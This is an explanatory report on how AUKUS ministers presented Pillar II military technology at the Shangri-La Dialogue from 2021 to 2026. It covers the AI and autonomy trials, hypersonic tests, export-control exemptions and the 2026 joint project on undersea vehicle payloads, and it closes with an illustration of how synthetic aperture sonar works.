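# AUKUS Pillar II at the Shangri-La Dialogue: allied military technology and the regional response, 2021 to 2026

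## The pact, its technology pillar and its first presentation in Singapore, 2021 to 2023

AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden, who then led the three countries, announced it on 15 September 2021. It has two parts. Under Pillar I, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines that carry only conventional weapons. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop and share other advanced military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), quantum devices and hypersonic missiles. Ministers have explained the pact to the region at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore.

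Morrison, Johnson and Biden (2021), in *Joint Leaders Statement on AUKUS*, made the submarines the partnership's "first initiative" and allowed 18 months to work out how Australia should get them. Two sentences near the end of the statement covered the technology programme, which was to begin with cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technology and "additional undersea capabilities". The leaders' stated aim for the programme was to improve joint capabilities and interoperability, meaning the ability of separate forces to work together.

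### A submarine programme and a research agenda

Pillar I has one customer and one kind of product, and since March 2023 it has had a timetable as well. The United States intends to sell Australia three Virginia-class submarines in the 2030s, and perhaps two more, according to US Indo-Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for the region. Australia and Britain will then build a new class called SSN-AUKUS. It comes from a British design and uses technology from all three countries, as Albanese, in *Joint Leaders Statement On AUKUS*, announced with his American and British counterparts. (Anthony Albanese had become Australia's prime minister in May 2022.)

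Pillar II is much looser. All three countries both supply and receive technology, in fields that have little in common. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022), an early official description from April of that year, contains no finished product, price or delivery date. Its closest thing to a schedule is a plan for first trials of underwater robots in 2023 and for quantum experiments over three years.

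The governments gave the technology work its own officials. The three national security advisers act as a Senior Officials Group, which met online in March 2022 to review progress and give direction. Two Joint Steering Groups, one for each pillar, sit below it. Both first met at the Pentagon in December 2021, five days apart, according to the UK government's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group meetings*. Working groups do the detailed work. By April 2022 there were seventeen, nine for the submarines and eight for everything else.

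Those eight groups match eight working areas. Four date from the founding statement, and the leaders added the other four in a statement in April 2022, which is available in PM Transcripts, the Australian government's archive of prime ministers' texts.

| Working area | Added | What the partners planned in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | 2021 | Autonomous underwater vehicles, with first trials in 2023 |
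| Quantum technologies | 2021 | Positioning, navigation and timing first |
| AI and autonomy | 2021 | Faster and more precise decisions; systems that hold up in contested conditions |
| Advanced cyber | 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
| Hypersonics and counter-hypersonics | 2022 | Faster development of both, without further detail |
| Electronic warfare | 2022 | Shared knowledge of how to operate when an enemy contests radio and radar signals |
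| Innovation | 2022 | Quicker military use of commercial technology |
| Information sharing | 2022 | Wider exchange of sensitive information, first of all for the other areas |

Innovation and information sharing are conditions for the other six areas. The Australian Department of Defence leaves them out of its current list. The page with that list also reports the May 2026 announcement of the first Pillar II "signature project", equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles.

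AI software can sort sensor data and pick out possible targets faster than human analysts can, and autonomy lets a vehicle continue its task without a crew or radio link. AUKUS defence ministers later said they wanted to use AI for force protection, precision targeting, and intelligence and surveillance, according to MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*.

Quantum sensors and clocks use the behaviour of individual atoms to measure motion and time very precisely. A submarine or aircraft carrying them could track its position without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam and which do not reach a submerged boat.

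Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, so a defender has little warning and cannot easily predict where they will strike. Counter-hypersonics covers the sensors and interceptors that might stop them. The announcement gave so little detail on this area that ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, could not tell whether it meant an extension of SCIFiRE, an existing US-Australian research programme, or the entry of Britain and Australia into other American projects.

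### The meeting in Singapore

The Shangri-La Dialogue is named after the hotel that hosts it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, has run it since 2002, with a break during the pandemic. Ministers and military chiefs attend, along with academics and journalists, but no government or treaty body is in charge. Singapore's defence ministry expected 42 countries and 37 delegates of ministerial rank in June 2022 (MINDEF, *Singapore To Host 19th Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2022). In 2024, 581 delegates attended (IISS, 2024).

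A head of government normally opens the weekend with a keynote on Friday evening, and plenary sessions fill the next two days. By tradition, the US defense secretary speaks first. In 2022 he and the Chinese minister each had a session alone, while other ministers spoke in threes, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. After the speeches, the chair calls on delegates by name and country. In one 2023 session, John Chipman, then head of IISS, took nine questions before the three ministers answered any of them (IISS, *Second Plenary Session*, 2023). One came from a Chinese general, who rebuked the Canadian minister on the stage. The questions are public and can be hostile, but a minister answering several at once can pass quickly over an awkward one.

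Much of the business happens in bilateral meetings elsewhere in the hotel. The IISS counted 121 of them in 2023, according to The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues*. In *Press conference, IISS Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (2022), Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said he had met more than fifteen defence ministers and two prime ministers that year, and had spent over an hour with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. It was the first meeting between Australian and Chinese defence ministers in three years.

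The Shangri-La Dialogue is useful to a minister with a pact to explain because neighbours, rivals and reporters are all in one building. The minister can put the official reason for the pact on record in the morning, take objections from the floor, and meet worried counterparts privately in the afternoon. Nothing said there is binding. The Strategist notes that the meeting requires neither consensus nor a final communiqué. A government that promises progress there still has to find the money, change its laws and build the equipment at home. The speeches are therefore good evidence of how ministers wanted AUKUS to look but reveal little about how far the work had got.

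### June 2022: a list of technologies

The first Dialogue after the announcement came three weeks after an election brought the Australian Labor Party to power. Labor had supported AUKUS in opposition, and Marles, also the new deputy prime minister, promised continuity in his speech. Marles (2022) said in *Address* that AUKUS would be "central" to defence policy. Besides delivering the submarines, it would guide faster development of advanced capabilities "where they have most impact". His examples were quantum technology, AI, undersea warfare, hypersonics and counter-hypersonics.

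That one sentence was all he said about Pillar II. He did not say what any of the technologies would do, which would come first or when Australian forces might have them. He mentioned cyber only as part of Australia's own plans from 2020, and he did not mention electronic warfare.

Marles gave a much fuller justification for military spending. He argued that China was carrying out the largest military build-up by any country since the Second World War. Every state had a right to modernise its forces, he said, but one that did so on such a scale had to be open about it and reassure its neighbours, or they would arm in response. He concluded from Russia's invasion of Ukraine that trade alone does not prevent war, and that an imbalance of military power can lead a government to believe it would gain from fighting. Australia's investments were meant to contribute to "an effective balance of military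 power", in which no state would reach that conclusion.

The speech applied this reasoning to defence investment in general. A year later, in *Speech*, Marles (2023) recalled that he had been describing investment "including through AUKUS". The argument is easy to follow for submarines or long-range missiles, because a rival can count them and weigh the danger. It is less obvious how a joint programme on quantum navigation would affect a rival's calculation, and Marles did not try to explain this. The demand for openness is also harder to meet in Pillar II, because one of its eight working areas is the sharing of secret information.

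The next day, Marles used technology sharing for a different purpose, to reassure delegates that AUKUS was unlike NATO. In *Q&A*, Marles (2022) told a Chinese delegate that AUKUS was "not a new NATO" and not an alliance, but "a technology sharing relationship". When a Japanese delegate asked about the spread of nuclear weapons, he answered that the submarines would have nuclear propulsion only and that cooperation on other technology would not extend to nuclear arms. At his press conference that day, however, the discussion of AUKUS covered only submarines. Reporters asked why Australia needed them and whether it could buy two Virginia-class boats by 2030. Marles replied that Australia had "no more important platform" than a long-range submarine.

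Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, also gave the technology work one sentence. After mentioning the submarines, he said AUKUS offered "the promise of progress across a range of emerging tech areas", from AI to hypersonics, which could strengthen deterrence, according to Defense News' *Austin talks Taiwan independence, Russia's invasion and AUKUS deal at security summit* (2022). Such brevity was not unusual that weekend. Austin gave as much detail as Marles did on AUKUS and the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, according to The Strategist's *Australia ticks strategic boxes in interesting times* (2022).

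Austin said more about American technology, including stealth aircraft, uncrewed platforms, long-range missiles and prototype lasers for shooting down missiles. *Austin Emphasizes Partnership as Path for Peace in Indo-Pacific*, Garamone's long article for the Pentagon's own news service, reported these remarks but did not mention AUKUS.

There is little record of British ministers discussing the subject that year. Neither Defense News nor The Strategist quoted one on AUKUS technology. At a breakfast meeting of the older Five Power Defence Arrangements, the high commissioner represented Britain, while Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand and Singapore sent their defence ministers.

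### June 2023: the submarines take over

The partners published their submarine plan three months before the next Dialogue, where Australia gave the keynote. AUKUS was now "a frequent topic of conversation" in the hotel, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *AUKUS already seems to have done its job*.

Albanese (2023), in *IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, spoke mostly about dialogue between Washington and Beijing, international rules and Australia's ties with its neighbours. On AUKUS, he mainly sought to show that it threatened none of these. He said that neither AUKUS nor the Quad altered Australia's commitment to regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and that his government had made more than 60 telephone calls to ASEAN members, Pacific countries and others before it announced the submarine plan. He also said Australia would meet its obligations under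 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Rarotonga, which makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. He repeated a statement by Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, that AUKUS and the Quad should be the region's partners and not its competitors.

Albanese called the submarines the biggest single leap in defence capability in Australia's history. He defended spending on "new capability and technology and personnel" as an investment in national defence and regional stability, aimed at preventing war. The quoted phrase is the keynote's closest reference to Pillar II, and he did not mention quantum technology, hypersonics or AI. The audience exchange published in *Q&A* (Albanese 2023) did not mention them either. The questioner referred to Australia's future submarines visiting Singapore, and the prime minister talked about Australia's identity and its relations with Asia.

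The following morning, in *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific*, Austin (2023) said the three countries were cooperating on "a range of path-breaking capabilities", then went straight on to the submarines. Moments earlier he had been more specific about Japan, saying the United States was working with it on uncrewed combat aircraft and defences against hypersonic weapons. Defence against hypersonic weapons is also a Pillar II subject, but he raised it as part of the partnership with Japan.

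Chipman's first question then gave Austin a clear opening to discuss AUKUS. It was about the part that AI, quantum technology, cyber and uncrewed vehicles might play in deterrence in the region. Austin talked about the Pentagon's budget, its new chief digital and AI officer and its conversations with industry, but did not mention AUKUS. When a Chinese delegate later raised the pact, Austin answered that it would give "a valued and highly capable ally" a generational capability, which in context can only mean the submarines.

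Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, based his speech on international rules, free trade and British values, and said that Britain's ways of supporting stability were "not primarily military". The Forces News summary of the speech, *Defence secretary commits to Indo-Pacific tilt in Singapore speech*, contains nothing on AUKUS, though Wallace may have mentioned it. In the discussion afterwards, he referred to the pact briefly in an answer about supply chains, saying that AUKUS was a collaboration but that Britain worked on cyber and other matters with many of the countries in the room.

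It was a defence minister from outside the pact, Canada's Anita Anand, who named Pillar II's subjects. James Crabtree, executive director of the IISS's Asian branch, reminded her that she had spoken of joining the non-nuclear part of AUKUS, and suggested that she settle it on the spot with Wallace, who was sitting beside her. Anand replied that Canada had deep strengths in quantum technology and AI and would keep collaborating with its allies. She did not ask to join, and Wallace did not respond to the suggestion when his turn came.

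This imbalance arose partly because, by mid-2023, the submarine programme had numbers, dates and a nuclear element that neighbouring governments wanted to hear about, while Pillar II was still mostly a set of working groups. That does not fully explain it, because the partners had demonstrated joint work on AI in Britain in April 2023, some six weeks before the Dialogue. Albanese and Austin did not mention the demonstration in Singapore. Neither did Marles, who called AUKUS "a capability and technology partnership" on the last day.

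## Trials, new trade rules and doubts about delivery, 2024 to 2025

At the June 2024 Dialogue, a British delegate asked Marles how quickly AUKUS might open to other countries and how far cooperation with Japan should go. Marles answered that AUKUS was "not an alliance" but "a technology-transferring arrangement", and that the three governments were willing to bring others into Pillar II. He said they first needed "runs on the board" (results of their own) so that there would be "something very significant to share". He acknowledged that it was still early, according to the transcript in the Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024).

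A country thinking of joining Pillar II would want equipment, software or data that its own forces could use, and a legal way to receive them. This is a reasonable but fairly strict test of the project. By the end of 2025 the partners had run many trials and rewritten their trade rules, but there was much less public evidence of technology ready to hand over.

### From a drone swarm to a submarine hunter

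The first joint AI trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Drones from the three countries flew as a swarm, searching for and tracking military vehicles on the ground. More than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors attended, according to Defence Connect's *UK hosts first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. Savage reported for the defence publisher Janes that the trial included Blue Bear Ghost and Insitu CT220 drones, a Challenger 2 tank, a robotic ground vehicle and several older armoured vehicles.

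The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that, for the first time, the teams retrained AI models while the drones were in the air and ran the same models on different countries' aircraft. A model that has learned to recognise one kind of vehicle can fail when the target or the landscape changes. If a crew can update it during the flight, nobody has to send the images back to a laboratory and wait. The exchange of models matters for a pact about sharing because it means that one country's software can work on another's drone. But the department published no detection rates or false alarm counts, so outsiders cannot tell how well the models worked.

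A second trial, TORVICE, tested whether robotic vehicles under attack could finish their missions and stay connected to the network, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at Cultana in South Australia. Britain sent two Viking robotic vehicles, and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors fitted with a US Army autonomy system. Australia attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their positioning, according to Janes (2024).

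Australia called TORVICE a success. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) says the trial was meant to "identify and resolve vulnerabilities" in autonomous systems. Such a trial can succeed because the vehicles fail in ways that reveal their weaknesses, so its success does not show that they would survive against a capable enemy.

In August 2024, two months after Marles's answer in Singapore, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced another drone trial. It reported significant improvements since the Upavon trial and said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*.

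The 2025 trials were closer to military use. At Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia that July, the partners used AI-equipped air, land and sea vehicles against a mock amphibious landing. They worked under a military headquarters and simulated the strikes. They also ran jointly developed software on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The P-8A hunts submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating microphones that pick up underwater sound. The software analyses data from all three countries' buoys and is meant to find a submarine faster than human operators can alone, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*.

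The P-8A software comes closer to meeting Marles's test than anything else the partners have described in public. It runs on an aircraft already in service, and another air force with P-8As could in principle adopt it. The department did not say how much faster it is, or whether crews kept using it after the exercise.

### Maritime Big Play

The naval trials are called Maritime Big Play. In October 2024, operators in the United States took control of uncrewed craft near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay took control of craft off the American coast. This form of interoperability is demanding because each side has to give the other access to its control system as well as its data.

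In July 2025 the partners worked with Japan on sending acoustic commands to a large uncrewed undersea vehicle. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle must either surface for instructions, and risk discovery, or receive acoustic signals, which carry little information. Late in 2025 a bigger event brought more than 200 military staff, scientists and company employees to Australia's east coast to test around 30 pieces of new equipment. Company engineers adapted their products during the event.

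All of this comes from the Australian Department of Defence, which reported no failures. That is hard to believe for 30 new devices in demanding sea conditions. The department also did not say how many of the devices any of the three navies then decided to buy, which would be more useful to know than the number tested.

### Hypersonic flights and atomic clocks

Hypersonics is the only field in which the partners published a budget and a schedule before 2026. In November 2024 they signed the Hypersonic Flight Test and Experimentation (HyFliTE) arrangement. It provides for up to six joint flight-test campaigns by 2028, with a funding pool of US$252 million, according to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Sign Landmark Hypersonics Agreement* (2024). The partners also share test ranges and technical data on heat-resistant materials, engines and guidance.

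The arrangement includes existing national programmes, as the Australian Department of Defence's *Accelerated delivery AUKUS Pillar II hypersonic systems* (2024) acknowledged, so some of the flights might have happened without AUKUS.

The first HyFliTE flight took place in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence said the flight tested key equipment and reduced the risk for later flights, but did not say what flew or how fast. The remaining flights are due between 2026 and 2028. The three countries also have other hypersonic projects, whose tests can be mistaken for HyFliTE flights. British and American laboratories, for example, ran an engine 233 times on the ground over six weeks, according to Defence Industry Europe's *AUKUS technology collaboration*. An American test vehicle cruised at hypersonic speed in early 2026, but Bistarkey (2026), in *Cassowary Vex Mission Success*, described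 it as part of a Pentagon programme called HyCAT.

Even less is public about quantum technology. In April 2022 the partners planned three years of quantum experiments. A little over three years later, in June and July 2025, scientists were still comparing clocks in a laboratory, using four Australian and four American optical atomic clocks at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The Australian Department of Defence did not mention a British clock. Comparing clocks side by side shows how far they drift apart, which matters for navigation without satellites. The department said the results would inform analysis of how such clocks "may be used" in future.

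### How the licence exemptions work

Trials like these depend on sending parts, software and drawings between countries, and American law used to make that slow. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover everything on the US Munitions List, including technical data and advice as well as weapons. If an American company wanted to send the design of a sonar part to a firm in Adelaide, which would then pass it to a British partner, both transfers would normally have needed State Department approval.

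Congress made an exemption possible in December 2023, provided that the State Department certified that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to America's. *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris 2024) said that in April 2024 the department reported progress but did not certify them. The exemption therefore did not yet exist when Marles spoke in Singapore that June. The department certified both countries on 15 August, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

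A company that wants to use it has to go through four checks, which the State Department set out in the Federal Register (2025):

1. The transfer has to start and finish inside Australia, Britain or the United States.
2. Everyone involved has to qualify. American firms must have registered with the State Department's defence trade office. British and Australian firms must become "Authorized Users", which means signing compliance terms and passing a government review.
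3. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
4. Other American laws still have to be met, including security rules and the requirement to notify Congress of certain large sales.

If the transfer passes, the company needs no licence, and even classified items can move this way. If it fails, the company applies for a licence as before, but on a shorter timetable of 30 days for work under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for the rest.

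American control continues after delivery. The Adelaide firm needs separate permission from Washington to sell a fourth country any product it makes from the American design.

The excluded list includes many missile and rocket technologies, some methods of preventing tampering, some classified electronics and part of the munitions category for submersible vessels. One company or group complained that this last entry would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS, but the department kept it. The list also includes classified payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, according to *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. That is awkward because the partners chose such payloads in May 2026 for their first signature project.

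By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. The Federal Register notice also gives the best available measure of what the list excludes. Over three months, State Department officials checked licence requests for the two countries and found that the list ruled out about 18% of them. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The percentage gives every application equal weight, but one for a classified sonar may matter more to Pillar II than a hundred for spare parts.

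Britain issued an open licence for the AUKUS countries that took effect on the same day as the American exemption. Australia amended its own law, and the new offences took effect in March 2025. The three countries' lists of exclusions differ, so a company has to check more than one before it can be sure that a joint project needs no licence.

A month after the exemption took effect, two senior House Republicans argued that it left in place restrictions that could hinder competition with China (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*).

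The rules have changed only a little since then. In December 2025 the State Department made the exemption final and added another, for certain transfers in support of the three countries' armed forces. Companies had asked for the second exemption because the main one applies only within the three countries, whose forces also deploy abroad. The department left the excluded list unchanged and promised a yearly review for five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to shorten the list, but the department had not published any change when Squire Patton Boggs wrote about the promise.

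In November 2026 the US State Department announced a wider reform, a "general license" that would approve some transfers in advance for trusted governments. It did not name the governments or the equipment (IANS, *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners*, 2026). On 3 December a senior official said that the administration hoped to move ahead soon (Brunnstrom, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, 2026).

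### Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea

These export rules largely determine what a fourth country could gain from Pillar II. The exemption applies to three countries that Congress named, and the State Department cannot add others alone. During the consultation, one respondent proposed an open licence for passing unclassified equipment on to NATO members and other close allies in support of AUKUS. The department refused, saying Congress had meant to ease trade among the three. Japan or New Zealand could take part in a trial, but the partners would still need American permission, under other rules, to give either country any controlled technology.

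Japan has come furthest of the countries outside AUKUS. The partners had announced shortly before the 2024 Dialogue that they were exploring cooperation with it, and Marles mentioned it by name. A year later, Japanese personnel took part in the acoustic experiment at Talisman Sabre. Japan is the only outside participant in the Australian department's record of Pillar II trials, which runs to July 2026, but it has not joined the programme.

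In September 2024 the three defence ministers said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about possible projects. Canada had signalled its interest the year before, in Singapore. It is better placed than the other two on American licensing, because it has its own licence exemption, which is much older than AUKUS, and benefits from the faster licensing timetable. When a respondent asked why Canada could not have the AUKUS exemption too, the State Department replied that the law did not include Canada.

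The history of the Canadian exemption suggests why Washington is cautious. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the State Department cut back the exemption in April 1999 after what it called unauthorised exports and re-exports of American equipment sent to Canada, and agreed to revise its rules again only when Ottawa promised tighter controls.

New Zealand and South Korea have made less progress. Neither appears in the Australian record of trials or has a place in the 2026 project, which includes only the original three partners. Marles had said that the timing depended "not so much" on the other countries as on the partners' own results. That was probably true in 2024, but it leaves out the legal limits on sharing technology. Even if the P-8A software is excellent, the AUKUS exemption would not allow a South Korean crew to have it.

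### May 2025: a call for restraint

The IISS gave Marles a session on arms control at the 2025 Dialogue. In *Address at 2025 Shangri-la Dialogue Plenary Session 3*, Marles (2025) mentioned AUKUS once, as the arrangement under which Australia was acquiring its submarines. He promised that Australia would comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as it did so, and said nothing about Pillar II.

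He did talk about military technology in general. He argued that the Cold War treaties limiting the number and type of weapons were collapsing. New technologies were also outpacing them, he said, listing cyber, weapons in space and "the ability to integrate nuclear weapons with autonomous systems". He called for a "new architecture of restraint" for these technologies, to be built "before they are fully integrated into military arsenals".

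That is difficult to reconcile with Pillar II, whose stated mission is to accelerate the development and delivery of advanced capabilities, including cyber and autonomy. If rules are supposed to come before the weapons, developing the weapons faster leaves less time to agree on them. Marles did not suggest a limit that the three partners might accept or a forum for negotiating one.

His position can fairly be defended. His example was autonomy joined to nuclear weapons, and he had told the Dialogue in 2022 that cooperation on other technology would not extend to nuclear arms. A drone that looks for tanks is very different from a machine that helps launch a nuclear missile. He said in the same speech that a stable order needs a balance of power as well as rules, and the Cold War agreements he admired came from governments that were arming heavily at the time. The UK government's *World first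 as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) listed a "shared focus" on safe and responsible AI among the features of the Upavon trial.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, one of the older agreements Marles praised, already restrains Pillar II. Governments use it to limit the spread of missiles and their parts. The State Department keeps many items controlled under the regime on its excluded list, so some hypersonic work still needs individual licences even among the three partners. Companies asked for looser wording and the department refused. Military AI has no comparable regime, and that was the gap Marles was describing. His call for new rules therefore does not contradict Pillar II outright, but it would carry more weight if he had said which of the partners' own projects the rules should cover.

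Pete Hegseth, the new US defense secretary, barely mentioned AUKUS that weekend. When a reporter asked about this, Marles said none of the partners felt a need "to be continually reiterating it". He called the pact "a technology cooperation agreement" and then spoke only about submarines, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop Interview* (2025). He also reused the phrase "runs on the board", this time about Australia's defence spending.

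### The American review and the meeting in Washington

In June 2025 the Trump administration disclosed that it was formally reviewing AUKUS. The news surprised legislators and foreign leaders, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth, counterparts praise AUKUS commitment after arrangement survives Pentagon review* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review* (2025) reported that officials in London and Canberra feared Washington might scrap the pact.

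In early December 2025 the Pentagon announced that it had completed its review of AUKUS and found ways to put the pact on the "strongest possible footing". It said the pact should go "full steam ahead", in President Trump's words. The Pentagon did not publish the review with the announcement, according to Exchange Monitor's *Pentagon completes AUKUS review, says agreement can move 'full steam ahead'* (2025). Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said the review contained recommendations and that Washington would decide whether to release it, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Breaking Defense described it as a review of Pillar I, and the public statements about it include no assessment of the technology work.

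Hegseth, Marles and John Healey, Britain's defence secretary, met at the Pentagon on 10 December. Healey said the three governments were "determined to reboot AUKUS", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening Remarks, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Washington D.C* (2025). The ministers also discussed how to speed up Pillar II projects, "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", according to the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025). That focus favours equipment that forces can use soon, such as undersea drones, over longer-term work such as quantum clocks.

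A reporter asked Marles afterwards whether the partners had agreed to narrow the list of technologies and start making progress. He replied that they had already made "a lot of progress", some of it classified. He conceded that they needed to concentrate on particular projects, and said the meeting had been about giving Pillar II "a sharpness", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop, Washington D.C* (2025). He would not name the projects, and the joint statement contained no budget or delivery date for any of them.

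## The first jointly funded project, 2026

On 30 May 2026, less than six months after the Washington meeting, Hegseth, Marles and Healey met at the US embassy in Singapore during the Shangri-La Dialogue. The three ministers announced that their countries would jointly fund payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs). A payload is whatever a UUV carries to do its job, such as a sonar or a mine. Enabling systems let the vehicle share information and work with other craft. The ministers called this the first Pillar II "signature project" and promised that deliveries would start in 2027.

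Healey said of AUKUS's earlier years that "we talked too much and delivered too little" (Australian Defence Ministers, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026). He added that this had changed under the three current governments. This account was generous to Marles, who had been defence minister for four of the partnership's nearly five years.

The announcement did change what reporters asked about. In 2022 their AUKUS questions to Marles had all been about submarines. On 31 May 2026 they asked him at least six about the undersea project and three about the submarines, even though the ministers had just changed the submarine plan. (Australia will now take three used Virginia-class boats, where it had expected two used and one new.)

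### The money

Marles put Australia's share at about A$80 million, according to Australian Defence Ministers' *Doorstop, Singapore* (2026). Healey pledged more than £150 million, which Breaking Defense converted to about US$202 million in *AUKUS partners sign agreement on underwater drones, speed up sub plan* (2026). Hegseth gave no figure, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

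Marles came closest to giving an American figure when he said the United States and Britain were making "comparable contributions", for a total of "hundreds of millions of dollars". But Britain's pledge is more than three times Australia's at recent exchange rates, so he used "comparable" too loosely for the American share to be estimated from his remark. Neither Marles nor Healey said how many years the money would cover.

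### Payloads for existing vehicles

Some of the press wrongly reported that the partners would build the vehicles themselves. The error appears in the headline of Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to develop UUVs with deliveries starting next year* (2026), although the article describes the project correctly. Hegseth may have contributed to the confusion by introducing the project as "focused on fielding advanced" UUVs. When a reporter raised the matter the next day, Marles replied, "this is not about the platform."

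Each country will keep its own vehicles. Australia has Ghost Shark, a large long-range UUV that the American company Anduril makes in Sydney, and the smaller Speartooth. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy*, the partners are developing shared technology to help such craft navigate, detect and attack.

The *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the first, each country develops payloads for a different type of effect, and the other two fit them to their own vehicles. In the second, the partners design and produce payloads together. The first deliveries should therefore be nationally developed payloads that all three navies can use. That makes the 2027 date easier to believe, as does Marles's comment that the countries had already done work individually and were "not starting from scratch".

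The promise of interchangeable payloads will be harder to keep. For a British sonar to work in Ghost Shark, it has to fit the available space, run on the vehicle's power supply and send its data in a form the vehicle's software can read. Its weight must not upset the vehicle's balance in the water. The fact sheet promises shared standards and common control systems but gives no details of either.

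### Seabed cables and undisclosed payloads

Marles's speech that day, *Address to the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Marles, 2026), was largely about the seabed. He told delegates that fifteen cables carry around 99% of Australia's internet traffic, and that many Pacific island nations depend on just one. He described how the tanker Eagle S had dragged its anchor nearly a hundred kilometres across the Gulf of Finland, cutting a power link and damaging four telecommunications lines. Taiwan had reported five cases of cable damage in 2025, up from three in each of the previous two years. Marles acknowledged that such incidents might be accidents, but argued that even accidents showed how vulnerable the cables were.

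Healey said the signature project would help the partners deal with threats to cables and pipelines, but it only partly fits the problem Marles described. Ships did the damage in the incidents Marles covered most fully, and many of the measures he proposed concerned ships: satellite surveillance, AI-enabled vessel tracking, shared data and stricter registration. A UUV can inspect a cable or look for a device left beside it, but it is not an obvious way to spot a tanker with its anchor down. The project's official missions also include strike, electronic warfare and anti-submarine warfare. In his speech, Marles mentioned AUKUS only in connection with the nuclear-powered submarines.

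When a reporter asked for examples of the payloads that a layman could understand, Marles called the question legitimate but declined to give any, saying the partners wanted to protect the technology. He also would not say whether the payloads were offensive or defensive. Healey had partly answered that question the day before, when he spoke of "sensors and weapons systems".

Reporters then asked Marles whether Australian drones would become more active around Taiwan and whether the project was aimed at China. He replied that Australia's objectives were "not about any particular country", and that its forces existed to deter coercion and contribute to regional stability. At the same press conference he repeated his complaint that China was building up its forces without "strategic reassurance", meaning an explanation of what the build-up was for. Marles gave a general purpose for Australia's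 own build-up but disclosed very little about what the new equipment could do.

### How the British-led payloads work

More detail emerged in November. Britain will lead the development of three payloads for all three countries' UUVs, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026). The payloads are a synthetic aperture sonar and two "deployable" devices: a sensor for hunting submarines and a "non-kinetic effector". The partners plan to have all three available from 2027. Naval Today says this work builds on the signature project. The date and the shared use match the project's first phase, so the payloads are probably Britain's contribution to it.

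An imaging sonar sends out pulses of sound, called pings, and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. Its beam spreads with distance, so the picture becomes coarser further away. The smallest detail that an ordinary sonar can resolve along the vehicle's track is roughly:

wavelength × range ÷ length of the sonar array

At 100 kHz, sound in seawater has a wavelength of about 1.5 cm. For an object 200 m away, a sonar array 1 m long has a resolution of 0.015 × 200 ÷ 1, or 3 m. Most sea mines are smaller than that and could easily be mistaken for rocks. To resolve 5 cm at the same distance, the sonar would need an array 60 m long, which no UUV could carry.

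A synthetic aperture sonar avoids this problem by moving a short array and combining successive pings. Each element of the array is small, so its beam is wide. A 10 cm element has a beam about 30 m across at a range of 200 m (0.015 × 200 ÷ 0.1). An object therefore stays in the beam while the vehicle travels 30 m, and a computer can combine the echoes from that stretch as though one long array had collected them.

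Because the transmitter moves with the receiver, each change of position alters the sound's path both on the way out and on the way back. The 30 m stretch is therefore as good as an ordinary 60 m array, and the sonar can resolve about 5 cm, half the length of the element. At 400 m the beam is twice as wide and the usable stretch twice as long, so the resolution is still 5 cm, although the echoes are fainter. Britain has not published its sonar's frequency or dimensions, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

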